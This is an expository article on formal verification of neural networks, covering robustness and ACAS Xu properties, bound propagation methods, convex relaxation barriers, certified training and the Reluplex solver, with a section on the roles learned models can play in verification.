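# Formal verification of neural networks, and whether one learned model can verify another

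## What is proved when a neural network is verified

Formal verification of a neural network means proving that the network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set. The set is usually infinite, so testing inputs one at a time cannot cover it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) traces the subject to the use of networks as controllers for autonomous systems and to the discovery that imperceptible changes to an image can flip the decision of an accurate classifier. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared verification tools since 2020, and thirteen took part in 2026. A newer question is whether learned models can do some of the verification, and what is guaranteed when they do.

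### Networks and properties

A network turns one list of numbers into another, layer by layer. Each unit in a layer multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. Most work on verification concerns the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The weights are set by training and do not change afterwards, so a ReLU network N is a mathematical function built from multiplication, addition and a maximum. Properties of N can be proved even if nobody can explain why the weights have the values they do.

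A property consists of a set X of inputs, a set Y of outputs and the statement

for all x in X, N(x) lies in Y.

An input in X whose output falls outside Y is a counterexample. A verifier is a procedure that takes a network and a property and answers "holds", "violated" or "unknown". In practice, verifiers search for a counterexample, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026). If the search shows that none can exist, the property holds, which is why the literature reports this result as "unsat", for unsatisfiable.

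The most widely studied property is local robustness. For an image x₀ with correct class c, a classifier is locally robust with radius ε if it assigns c to every image that differs from x₀ by at most ε in each pixel value. X is then a box around x₀, written ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, and Y contains the outputs in which c has the highest score. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, describes a benchmark that uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with ε = 2/255. Each of an image's 3,072 colour values may change by up to two steps in either direction on the usual scale from 0 to 255. This allows up to 5³⁰⁷² different images, far too many to run the network on each one.

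Each such proof concerns a single photograph. To assess a classifier, researchers attempt a proof for each image in a test set and report the certified accuracy, which is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved it robust. One of the CIFAR-10 networks in the competition had a plain accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04%. Neither figure guarantees anything about a new photograph, because no one has checked the box of inputs around it.

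Unlike robustness, the properties verified for ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, depend on what the inputs mean. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues turn advisories to an aircraft (the "ownship") when another (the "intruder") comes near. The original design looked up its advisories in a 2-gigabyte table. Engineers then replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes. The previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network runs. Each network has five inputs, 300 ReLU units in six layers, and five outputs. The outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, where a weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

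Engineers wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 3 describes a head-on encounter:

| Input | Range in property 3 |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | −0.06 to 0.06 radians |
| Heading of the intruder relative to the ownship's | 3.10 to π radians |
| Speed of the ownship | 980 to 1,200 feet per second |
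| Speed of the intruder | 960 to 1,200 feet per second |

For every combination of values in these ranges, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved this for all 42 networks tested, using a solver built for ReLU networks, in just under eight hours of computing. The benchmark has since become routine. In the 2026 competition, it consisted of 186 pairs of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds on each. Three tools settled every pair, and the property holds in 139 and is violated in 47.

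The proof of property 3 covers aircraft that are approaching each other at more than 1,900 feet per second and are less than a second from meeting. A strong turn moves the ownship sideways by roughly 20 feet in that time. The property is true and sensible to require, but turning hardly helps by then. Whether the networks keep aircraft apart depends on a long sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft move in between, which no property of a single network execution covers. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the full loop under the generous assumptions that sensors are perfect, aircraft comply instantly with advisories and the intruder flies straight, and still found encounters that end in a collision.

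A "violated" result needs just as much interpretation. Property 2 is that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory for a distant and much slower intruder. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks they checked. This was acceptable behaviour, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. But the counterexample to property 8 was an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. This was a real defect, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

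Some properties compare two runs of a network. Global robustness, for example, requires that any two inputs close to each other, wherever they lie, give similar outputs. Such a property still fits the form above if one treats two side-by-side copies of the network as one larger network. This doubles the number of ReLU units and makes X much larger, and Katz and colleagues managed it only for small networks. Nearly every result in the field also needs a qualification, because computers run networks in rounded arithmetic, while verifiers often treat them as functions on exact real numbers, as Roy, Antony and colleagues point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026).

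### Why "unknown" is safe and a wrong "holds" is not

A verifier is sound if it answers "holds" only when the property does hold. It is complete if, given enough time, it always answers "holds" or "violated". Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Many fast and useful methods are sound but incomplete. They compute bounds on the network's outputs and answer "unknown" when those bounds are too loose to decide the question. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of networks, describes this as a "don't know" state, in which the statement is true but the verifier cannot prove it. Complete verifiers also leave questions undecided when they run out of time. On the CIFAR-10 network with 66.04% certified accuracy, the competition's winning tool, α,β-CROWN, left 658 of 10,000 questions undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

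After an "unknown", engineers know no more than before, and they can run the verifier longer, choose a smaller X, retrain the network or keep some other safeguard in place. A wrong "violated" does little harm if the verifier must supply its counterexample, since anyone can run the network on that input and check. A wrong "holds" is harder to detect because it is a claim about infinitely many inputs and looks exactly like a correct one. It also gives people a reason to stop searching for the failure.

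The scoring of VNN-COMP follows this reasoning only in part. A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing and an incorrect answer of either kind loses 150, so one mistake cancels fifteen correct answers. One entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs, searches from the most promising samples for extreme outputs, and answers "holds" if the extremes it finds stay within Y. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", because the search may have missed a more extreme output. SobolBox gave 157 correct answers on ACAS Xu and incurred no penalty, but on a benchmark of image generators it gave 19 correct answers out of 21 and was penalised for the other two, for a total of −110.

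### A network small enough to work by hand

Let x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1], and define

z₁ = x₁ + x₂  
z₂ = x₁ − x₂  
y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂).

This is a complete network with two inputs, two ReLU units and one output. Vorobyov and Ilyushin use the same two sums, without the ReLU units, to compare methods. The property to prove is that y ≤ 2.5 for every point of the square. A few values:

| x₁ | x₂ | z₁ | z₂ | y |
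|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The largest value in the table, 2, is the network's true maximum, which it reaches along the whole edge x₁ = 1. The property therefore holds with a margin of 0.5. Checking eight points, or even eight million, is not enough to prove this.

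### Tests, samples and proofs

If the required limit were 1.99 instead of 2.5, the property would be false. The violations would all lie close to that one edge and make up about one point in 400. A test of 100 points drawn uniformly at random would have a 78% chance of finding no violation.

Passing the tests shows that the network satisfies the property at those hundred points. Because the points are independent random draws, the tests also put a bound on the failure rate over all inputs. If the network fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance of n draws without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after n independent samples with no failures, one can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n, which is 3% for 100 samples. The true rate here is 0.25%, so the statement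 is correct, but the property is still false because the network fails on some inputs.

The same arithmetic applies to aircraft. Before the work on formal proofs, certification of the collision avoidance system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues judged insufficient to rule out faulty behaviour. If those encounters had been independent draws from real traffic and none had gone wrong, the 95% bound would be two failures per million encounters, which still allows for 2,000 failures in a billion. The bound also covers only the distribution the samples came from, so it no longer applies if traffic patterns change. It offers little protection against an adversary who searches for the one bad image in a box instead of drawing images at random.

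A proof over all of X involves no distribution or confidence level, and an adversary confined to X cannot find a violation. Sampling, however, works on anything that can be run, whatever its size or internal structure. Two of the 2026 entrants, NNV and n2v, include sampling-based methods alongside their exact ones. NNV's developers say that theirs works better on larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

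### Four roles for a learned model

In the cases so far, an ordinary program examines one learned model, the network being verified. Learned models can also help with the examination, in at least four roles.

A learned model proposes a proof, a bound or a way of splitting the problem into cases, and an exact method checks the proposal. As long as the check is sound, a bad proposal only wastes time. Control engineers, for instance, train a network to mark out a set of states that a machine should never leave once it enters. The set is a guess until a verifier has checked the entire state space. The 2026 competition included twelve claims of this kind, under the name cersyve, and the verifiers proved six and found counterexamples to the other six.

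A learned model can also write the verifier's code. The tool vibecheck, which came second in VNN-COMP 2026, was built over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It uses familiar exact techniques, so its guarantees depend on whether the code implements them correctly. The same is true of human-written code, though people may have a better idea of where their own mistakes tend to be.

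The third role is that of a reference model, which helps to state the property. Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits must handle slanted writing. No simple formula describes all slanted digits, so one competition benchmark uses a generative network trained to produce them. The generator is attached to the classifier, and verifiers must determine whether the classifier is right on everything the generator can produce from a given range of settings. Verifiers proved 64 of the 72 instances and found counterexamples to the other eight. Those 64 proofs are exact, but they cover only what the generator can produce, so they do not extend to any slant that people use but the generator never produces.

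Finally, a learned model can act as the judge, with its verdict accepted without an exact check. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes pipelines in which a trained model decides whether a retrieved passage supports a claim. Such judges are used because they can assess statements that nobody knows how to write as a pair of sets X and Y. Unless someone proves something about the judge itself, the evidence for its verdicts comes from tests and samples, and the best upper bound on its error rate from n samples without an error is 3/n.

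## Bound propagation and what it cannot prove

Bound propagation tries to prove a property, such as y ≤ 2.5 for the small network above, without running the network on individual inputs. The verifier starts from the limits on the inputs and computes, layer by layer, limits that the network's values cannot exceed. If the output limits lie inside Y, the property holds. Otherwise, the answer is "unknown". Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools in the 2026 competition combine bound propagation with case splitting. Tighter bounds leave fewer cases to examine.

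### Intervals

The simplest version keeps two numbers for every unit, a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Take a layer with weight matrix W and bias b, and write W as W⁺ + W⁻, where W⁺ holds the positive entries and W⁻ the negative ones. The limits after the layer are

l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b  
u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

A weighted sum is smallest when every input with a positive weight is at its lower limit and every input with a negative weight is at its upper limit, and largest when these are reversed. The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so if its input lies in [l, u], its output lies in [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)].

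In the running example, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2. For z₂ = x₁ − x₂, the formulas give a lower bound of −1 − 1 = −2 and an upper bound of 1 + 1 = 2. Each ReLU then outputs a value between 0 and 2, so y lies between 0 and 4. Since 4 is more than 2.5, these bounds don't settle whether the property holds.

The intervals for z₁ and z₂ are both exact, but combining them introduces an error. An output of 4 would require z₁ = z₂ = 2, but z₁ + z₂ equals 2x₁, which is never more than 2. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) give an extreme case in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*: for x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, because it treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated numbers. The advantage of intervals is speed. Each layer needs about two matrix multiplications, so the whole analysis takes little longer than running the network twice.

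### Straight lines in place of the ReLU

Linear relaxation preserves some of these relationships by bounding each unit with a linear function of earlier units instead of a constant. The sums in a network are already linear, so only the ReLUs need replacing. When l ≥ 0, ReLU(z) is simply z over the whole range, and when u ≤ 0 it is 0. Neither case loses anything. The trouble comes from unstable neurons, those with l < 0 < u, where the graph of the ReLU has a kink inside the range. Two lines then enclose it:

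αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the kink. The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −lu/(u − l), so the bounds are loosest when the input range extends far on both sides of zero.

The methods CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019), which are mathematically identical, use these lines to work backwards from the output. To find an upper bound, the verifier replaces each ReLU with its upper line if its coefficient is positive and its lower line if its coefficient is negative. It then writes each z in terms of the previous layer and repeats the procedure until only the inputs remain. The resulting linear function is largest at a corner of the input box, and the signs of its coefficients show which corner.

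In the example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so the upper line is z/2 + 1 and

y ≤ (z₁/2 + 1) + (z₂/2 + 1) = (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The input x₂ cancels, as it should. This is a clear improvement on 4, but the property is still unknown.

Constructing the lines requires l and u for every unstable neuron. In a deeper network, the verifier finds these bounds by treating each neuron as if it were the output and substituting backward. Each layer needs its own pass through all the layers before it, so the amount of computation grows roughly with the square of the depth. These passes consist of matrix products, which run efficiently on graphics processors.

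### Choosing the slopes, and zonotopes

The upper bound just computed contains no lower lines, so the choice of α made no difference to it. A lower bound shows what α does. The running network satisfies y ≥ x₁, since y is in fact equal to x₁ + max(|x₁|, |x₂|). With lower lines α₁z₁ and α₂z₂, the bound is

y − x₁ ≥ (α₁ + α₂ − 1)x₁ + (α₁ − α₂)x₂ ≥ −|α₁ + α₂ − 1| − |α₁ − α₂|.

CROWN and DeepPoly typically set each slope to 0 or 1, depending on l and u. All four combinations give −1 here, so none of them proves the property. Setting both slopes to ½ gives 0 and proves it.

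α-CROWN uses gradient ascent to find slopes that raise the bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any moment, and a trained network can safely supply the slopes. A bad choice makes the bound looser but never wrong. Each step of the search repeats the backward pass. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that optimised slopes add no looseness if the inputs to a layer of ReLUs can take every combination of values within their intervals. α-CROWN's bounds are loose because it assumes that they can.

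Zonotopes are another way to keep track of shared inputs. Here the lower line is parallel to the upper one, and an unknown number e between −1 and 1 stands for the position between the two. In the example, ReLU(z) becomes z/2 + ½ + e/2, and the output becomes

y = x₁ + 1 + e₁/2 + e₂/2.

A zonotope is the set of all points reachable from a centre by adding multiples of such unknowns. A single forward pass is enough, but every unstable neuron adds an unknown, so the table of coefficients grows from layer to layer. The fixed lower slope is also a disadvantage. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that CROWN and DeepPoly got better results by dropping it. Two of the 2026 entrants, CORA and PyRAT, still rely on zonotopes, and PyRAT's developers found them convenient for the newer kinds of property that relate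 several inputs or several networks.

| Method | Limits on y | Lower limit on y − x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 4 | −1 |
| Lines, both lower slopes 0 | 0 to 3 | −1 |
| Lines, both lower slopes 1 | −2 to 3 | −1 |
| Lines, slopes optimised for each question | 0 to 3 | 0 |
| Zonotope | −1 to 3 | 0 |
| True values | 0 to 2 | 0 |

The zonotope's lower bound on y is looser than the one from plain intervals, so tools often compute several kinds of bound and keep the tightest.

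### Why the upper bound stops at 3

Better lines cannot bring the bound below 3. The upper line touches the ReLU's graph at both ends of the interval, so lowering it would exclude values that the neuron can produce. The tightest convex region around one unstable ReLU is the triangle given by a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where a is the ReLU's output. A linear programming solver can apply all three constraints to every neuron at once, but it still returns 3. This is because at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, both z₁ and z₂ are 1, and each triangle allows an output of 1.5 where the real ReLU gives 1.

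Each triangle has to be valid over the neuron's whole interval, including the end where z = 2. The two neurons can never both be at that end, because they share their inputs. As (x₁, x₂) ranges over the square, the pair (z₁, z₂) covers only the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2, which is half the area of the box that the two intervals describe. Over the diamond, a stronger constraint on both neurons together is valid:

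ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1.

Both sides of the inequality equal 2 at the diamond's corners (2, 0) and (0, 2), and 0 at (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Because the left side is convex and the right side is linear, an inequality that holds at the corners holds throughout the diamond. Substituting back gives y ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ 2. This bound is the true maximum, and it finally proves the property y ≤ 2.5.

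A second argument gives the same result. Because x₁ is at most 1 and x₂ lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂ and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, so the two ReLUs add up to at most 2. Each constraint involves a single ReLU, but it uses x₂ separately as well as the sum that enters the ReLU. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents a relaxation that uses several inputs of a neuron jointly in this way, along with a fast propagation algorithm that gives tighter bounds than the triangles can. In the literature on the limits of "single-neuron" relaxations, the term means relaxations that relate a ReLU's output only to its own summed input z.

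*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weakness to build hard test cases. Its networks are made from pairs of units that receive the same value s plus different constants, such as ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(s). This difference is never negative, but for s between −2 and 2, relaxing each unit with its own triangle allows it to fall to −0.5. A network with many such pairs is robust by construction, and a person can see why in one line of algebra, but a verifier that relaxes the units separately may fail to prove it.

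### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019 there were many methods of this type, and nobody knew how much they could improve. Salman and colleagues first proved that the triangles limit all of them, including methods that solve the dual of the optimisation problem, which might have been expected to do better. They then measured how far existing methods were from that limit. For each image, they solved linear programs to find the lowest and highest value of every neuron, layer by layer, and then one more program for each wrong class. The computation used more than 22 years of processor time, spread across a cluster of 1,000 machines.

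The table gives their results for small networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Each network has two hidden layers of 100 units each. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the percentages are shares of the test images.

| How the network was trained | ε | Proved by a fast linear method | Proved with the best triangles | Proved by an exact solver within its one-hour limit | Correct and not broken by an attack |
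|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.03 | 24.15% | 34.30% | 51.33% | 79.63% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 28.66% | 38.41% | 65.63% | 84.14% |
| For verifiability | 0.1 | 81.68% | 82.76% | 85.55% | 86.61% |

For the first two networks, that computing raised the share of proved images by about ten percentage points. The exact solver raised it by another 17 and 27 points, even though it left many cases unfinished. The relaxation, rather than the networks, therefore accounted for most of the missing proofs. A second experiment measured the largest radius that each method could certify, on ten images per data set. On MNIST, for networks not trained to be verifiable, the smallest change that produced a successful attack was 1.5 to 5 times as large as that radius.

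Later tools got past this barrier by splitting into cases or adding joint constraints, so the percentages no longer describe the best tools. The limit still applies to any method that does neither. SuperSimple, an entrant in the 2026 competition, gives a rough measure of its effect. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if none of them settles the question. It proved 544 properties, while the winner proved 1,982. This comparison somewhat understates SuperSimple's performance, because it entered only 17 benchmarks to the winner's 24, and because the designers of some benchmarks had removed every case that CROWN could prove by itself.

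### What no relaxation can do

The barrier might have been specific to the networks people had tested. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) asked more generally which functions can be expressed by at least one ReLU network whose range a given relaxation computes exactly on every box of inputs.

For functions of one variable, tighter relaxations can analyze more functions exactly. Intervals are enough for every piecewise linear function that only rises or only falls, but not for |x|. DeepPoly and triangle relaxations also handle all convex piecewise linear functions, and joint constraints on several neurons handle every continuous piecewise linear function. With two variables, single-neuron relaxations fail even on max(x₁, x₂), and no ReLU network that computes it has an exact triangle analysis. A person can easily find the range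 of this function over a box by evaluating it at two corners, because the maximum rises with both inputs.

The function max(x₁, x₂) is usually built as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). When both inputs are between 0 and 1, the triangle's upper line gives (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which can reach 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows that adding the constraint ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂ restores the exact answer. This is one of the two constraints that gave the bound of 2 in the running example.

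Mao and colleagues prove that joint constraints do not solve the problem, however many are used, and they have formalised the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Their example has a first layer with two outputs, u₁ and u₂, that can produce the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for every pair that the first layer can produce, and 0 at (1, 1). Any convex region that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also contain their midpoint, (1, 1). A relaxation that goes through the network one layer at a time therefore has to include (1, 1), so its lower bound is 0 or less, even if it uses the tightest convex region for each layer. Scaling up the last layer's weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

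Constraints that span several layers do not help in general either. If each constraint can cover only a fixed fraction of the layers, however large, adding layers that pass their values on unchanged can push the two critical parts of the network too far apart for a single constraint to cover both. Only a relaxation of the entire network is always exact, and computing one is no easier than solving the original problem. Mao and colleagues call this the universal convex barrier.

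Case splitting restores exactness if the values at every layer form a convex region on each piece of the input set. Joint constraints can reduce the number of pieces needed. Under the stopping rules that Mao and colleagues assume, the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more pieces than single-neuron relaxations. In one example, it needs exponentially fewer pieces and exponentially less running time than case splitting with DeepPoly. The general result covers only the number of pieces, though, and joint constraints take considerably more computation.

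### Joint constraints at an affordable price

To get most of the benefit with much less computation, Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute joint bounds for only a few neurons and use ordinary single-neuron bounds for the rest. They choose those few with the rules verifiers already use to decide which neuron to split on, because these rules identify where single-neuron bounds are poor. With this addition, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more robustness questions about fully connected MNIST networks and took 17% less time. Shmuel and Katz compared their method only with other bounding methods inside Marabou, so the result does not show how it would compare with the leading GPU-based tools.

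Chiu and colleagues work on a different kind of perturbation, in which the attacker may change any pixel but the square root of the sum of the squared changes must be at most ρ. The possible inputs then form a ball instead of a box. Interval bounds are especially loose here, because the corners of the smallest box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, that is a factor of about 55.

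The established remedy is semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices that can describe balls and their images well, but it becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 neurons. Linear bound propagation copes with millions. Chiu and colleagues keep the exact shape into which the first layer's weights turn the ball, and replace the expensive matrix condition with a stricter one that is cheap to check. The stricter condition costs some tightness but keeps the bounds valid. On one CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples, with ρ = 32/255, the methods compare as follows:

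| Method | Images proved robust | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 0.5% | 2.5 seconds |
| β-CROWN (similar bounds, with case splitting) | 12.5% | 122 seconds |
| New method, no case splitting | 39.5% | 25 seconds |
| New method, with case splitting | 49% | 49 seconds |

At most 63.5% of the images can be proved robust, because attacks succeed on the rest. In this setting, a better relaxation helped far more than a long search with a poor one. This may not hold for the more common per-pixel perturbations, where the inputs do form a box and α-CROWN loses less precision.

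### Training a network to suit its verifier

In the MNIST results of Salman and colleagues, even the fast linear method came within four points of the exact answer on the network trained for verifiability, unlike on the other networks. The tightness of the bounds depends on the network's weights, so whoever trains the network can influence it.

Two networks can compute the same function and still differ greatly under analysis. Consider a function that is 1 up to x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. Both of these networks compute it:

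ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))  
1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

For x between 0 and 2, interval propagation gives the exact range, 0 to 1, for the first network. For the second it gives −1 to 2, because it ignores that the two ReLUs rise together. In a 2019 paper, Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded set and any tolerance δ > 0, some ReLU network approximates the function to within δ, and interval propagation on that network gives the function's range on every box to within δ. So for any accurate and robust network, there is another that behaves almost identically and that interval propagation, the method needing the least computation, can verify. The theorem puts no useful limit on the verifiable network's size and gives no way of finding it by training.

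Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, then proved negative results about interval analysis. For three points on a line, spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, a classifier can be robust at every radius below 1, but no ReLU network allows interval analysis to prove this for all those radii. The limit is stricter for networks with one hidden layer. For these networks, interval analysis cannot prove robustness at a radius α of at most 1 for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more such points. With α = 0.5, the limit applies from nine points upward, even though robust networks with one hidden layer exist for any number of points.

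The positive and negative theorems are compatible. For a fixed radius such as 0.9, the 2019 theorem guarantees a network that intervals can verify, but for each such network, interval verification fails at some radius closer to 1. Mirman and colleagues offer their result as a reason certified networks are so much less accurate than ordinary ones. It can be at most part of the reason, since benchmarks use one fixed radius and networks with many layers.

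Training for verifiability, or certified training, changes how the loss is computed. Ordinary training computes it from the network's scores for each image. Interval-bound training instead propagates the whole box around the image and computes the loss from the worst scores that the limits allow, which are the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limits for all the others. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights so that these limits separate the classes. This favours networks like the first of the two above.

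Although intervals are the loosest relaxation, networks trained with them have generally done better than those trained with tighter bounds. Jovanović and colleagues, cited in the 2023 paper by Baader and colleagues, explain this by arguing that tighter relaxations can make the loss jump, or react too sharply, when the weights change slightly, which makes gradient descent unreliable. Intervals avoid both problems, but they restrict the weights so heavily that accuracy on unperturbed inputs suffers. Newer methods loosen this restriction. MTL-IBP, for example, trains on a weighted mixture of the interval loss and the loss on adversarial examples found by an attack, and relies on a stronger verifier after training to prove what intervals cannot.

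Ladner and colleagues give results for six networks trained with MTL-IBP, which their benchmark's designer describes as state of the art. The first is the CIFAR-10 network from the previous section. α,β-CROWN had the same limit of 1,000 seconds per image for all six. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Data set and ε | Network | Plain accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
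|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers were already more than 95% accurate in 2019. A guarantee at ε = 2/255 therefore lowers plain accuracy by at least ten points, and one at 8/255 lowers it by nearly forty. Progress at the larger radius has been slow. The best certified network that Baader and colleagues could cite in 2019 had a plain accuracy of 49.49% and a certified accuracy of 32.04%. The standard network in the table is about 8 points higher in plain accuracy and 3.5 points higher in certified accuracy.

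Better bounds would recover little of this loss at 8/255, where the verifier left fewer than 2% of the images undecided. Most of the missing certified accuracy there comes from images that the network misclassifies, either unmodified or after a permitted change. The verifier matters more at 2/255. The wide network has lower certified accuracy than the standard network, but it could reach 74.61% if all its undecided images turned out to be robust, while the standard network could reach at most 72.62%, so it remains unknown which of the two is more robust.

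## Complete verifiers: SMT solving, integer programming and branch and bound

Relaxing each ReLU separately cannot bring the upper bound in the running example below 3, although the true maximum is 2. Complete verifiers close such gaps by splitting the problem into cases. Each case fixes the sign of some neurons' inputs, so those neurons need no relaxation. Once every unstable neuron has a fixed sign, the network is linear and a linear program gives the exact answer. But n unstable neurons have 2ⁿ combinations of signs, so a practical verifier has to finish long before trying them all.

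### Reluplex

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. One part of the solver chooses between alternatives such as "z ≥ 0 or z < 0", and another checks whether the resulting inequalities can all hold at once. To verify a network, one uses the solver to search for a counterexample. The obvious encoding turns every ReLU into a choice between its two cases, so with n ReLUs the solver may have to check all 2ⁿ combinations. Katz and colleagues observed this in practice and found that the encoding worked only for very small networks.

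The Reluplex solver delays choosing between each ReLU's two linear cases for as long as it can. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. Simplex starts with values that may break some of the constraints and adjusts variables until all constraints hold or no adjustment can help. Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, b for its input and f for its output. It first treats them as unrelated, so f may differ from ReLU(b), and repairs the mismatch later.

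Katz and colleagues work through a small example, the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They ask whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1, and they start with every variable set to 0.

| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Constraint still broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y ≥ 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y = f₁ + f₂ |
| Raise f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ = ReLU(b₁) |
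| Raise b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ = x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ = −x |
| Lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | none |

The last row is a genuine run of the network, so the answer is yes, and Reluplex found it without splitting on either neuron.

Repairs do not always converge. If Reluplex has repaired the same ReLU five times, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by experiment, it splits on that neuron and searches the cases b ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0 separately. The solver also derives tighter limits on the variables as it runs, and these often show that a neuron can only be on one side of zero. After splits on about 10% of the neurons, the tighter limits often determined the side for all the others. When the solver finds a contradiction, it traces which split caused it. If the cause is the fifth of eight nested splits, the solver abandons the sixth, seventh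 and eighth at once.

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about two ACAS Xu networks. All eight questions had solutions, and each had a four-hour time limit.

| Solver | Questions solved | Seconds per solved question |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 | – |
| Z3 | 0 | – |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 |
| MathSat | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 each |
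| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 |

Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, was the fastest when it could avoid splitting into cases and ran out of time whenever it could not.

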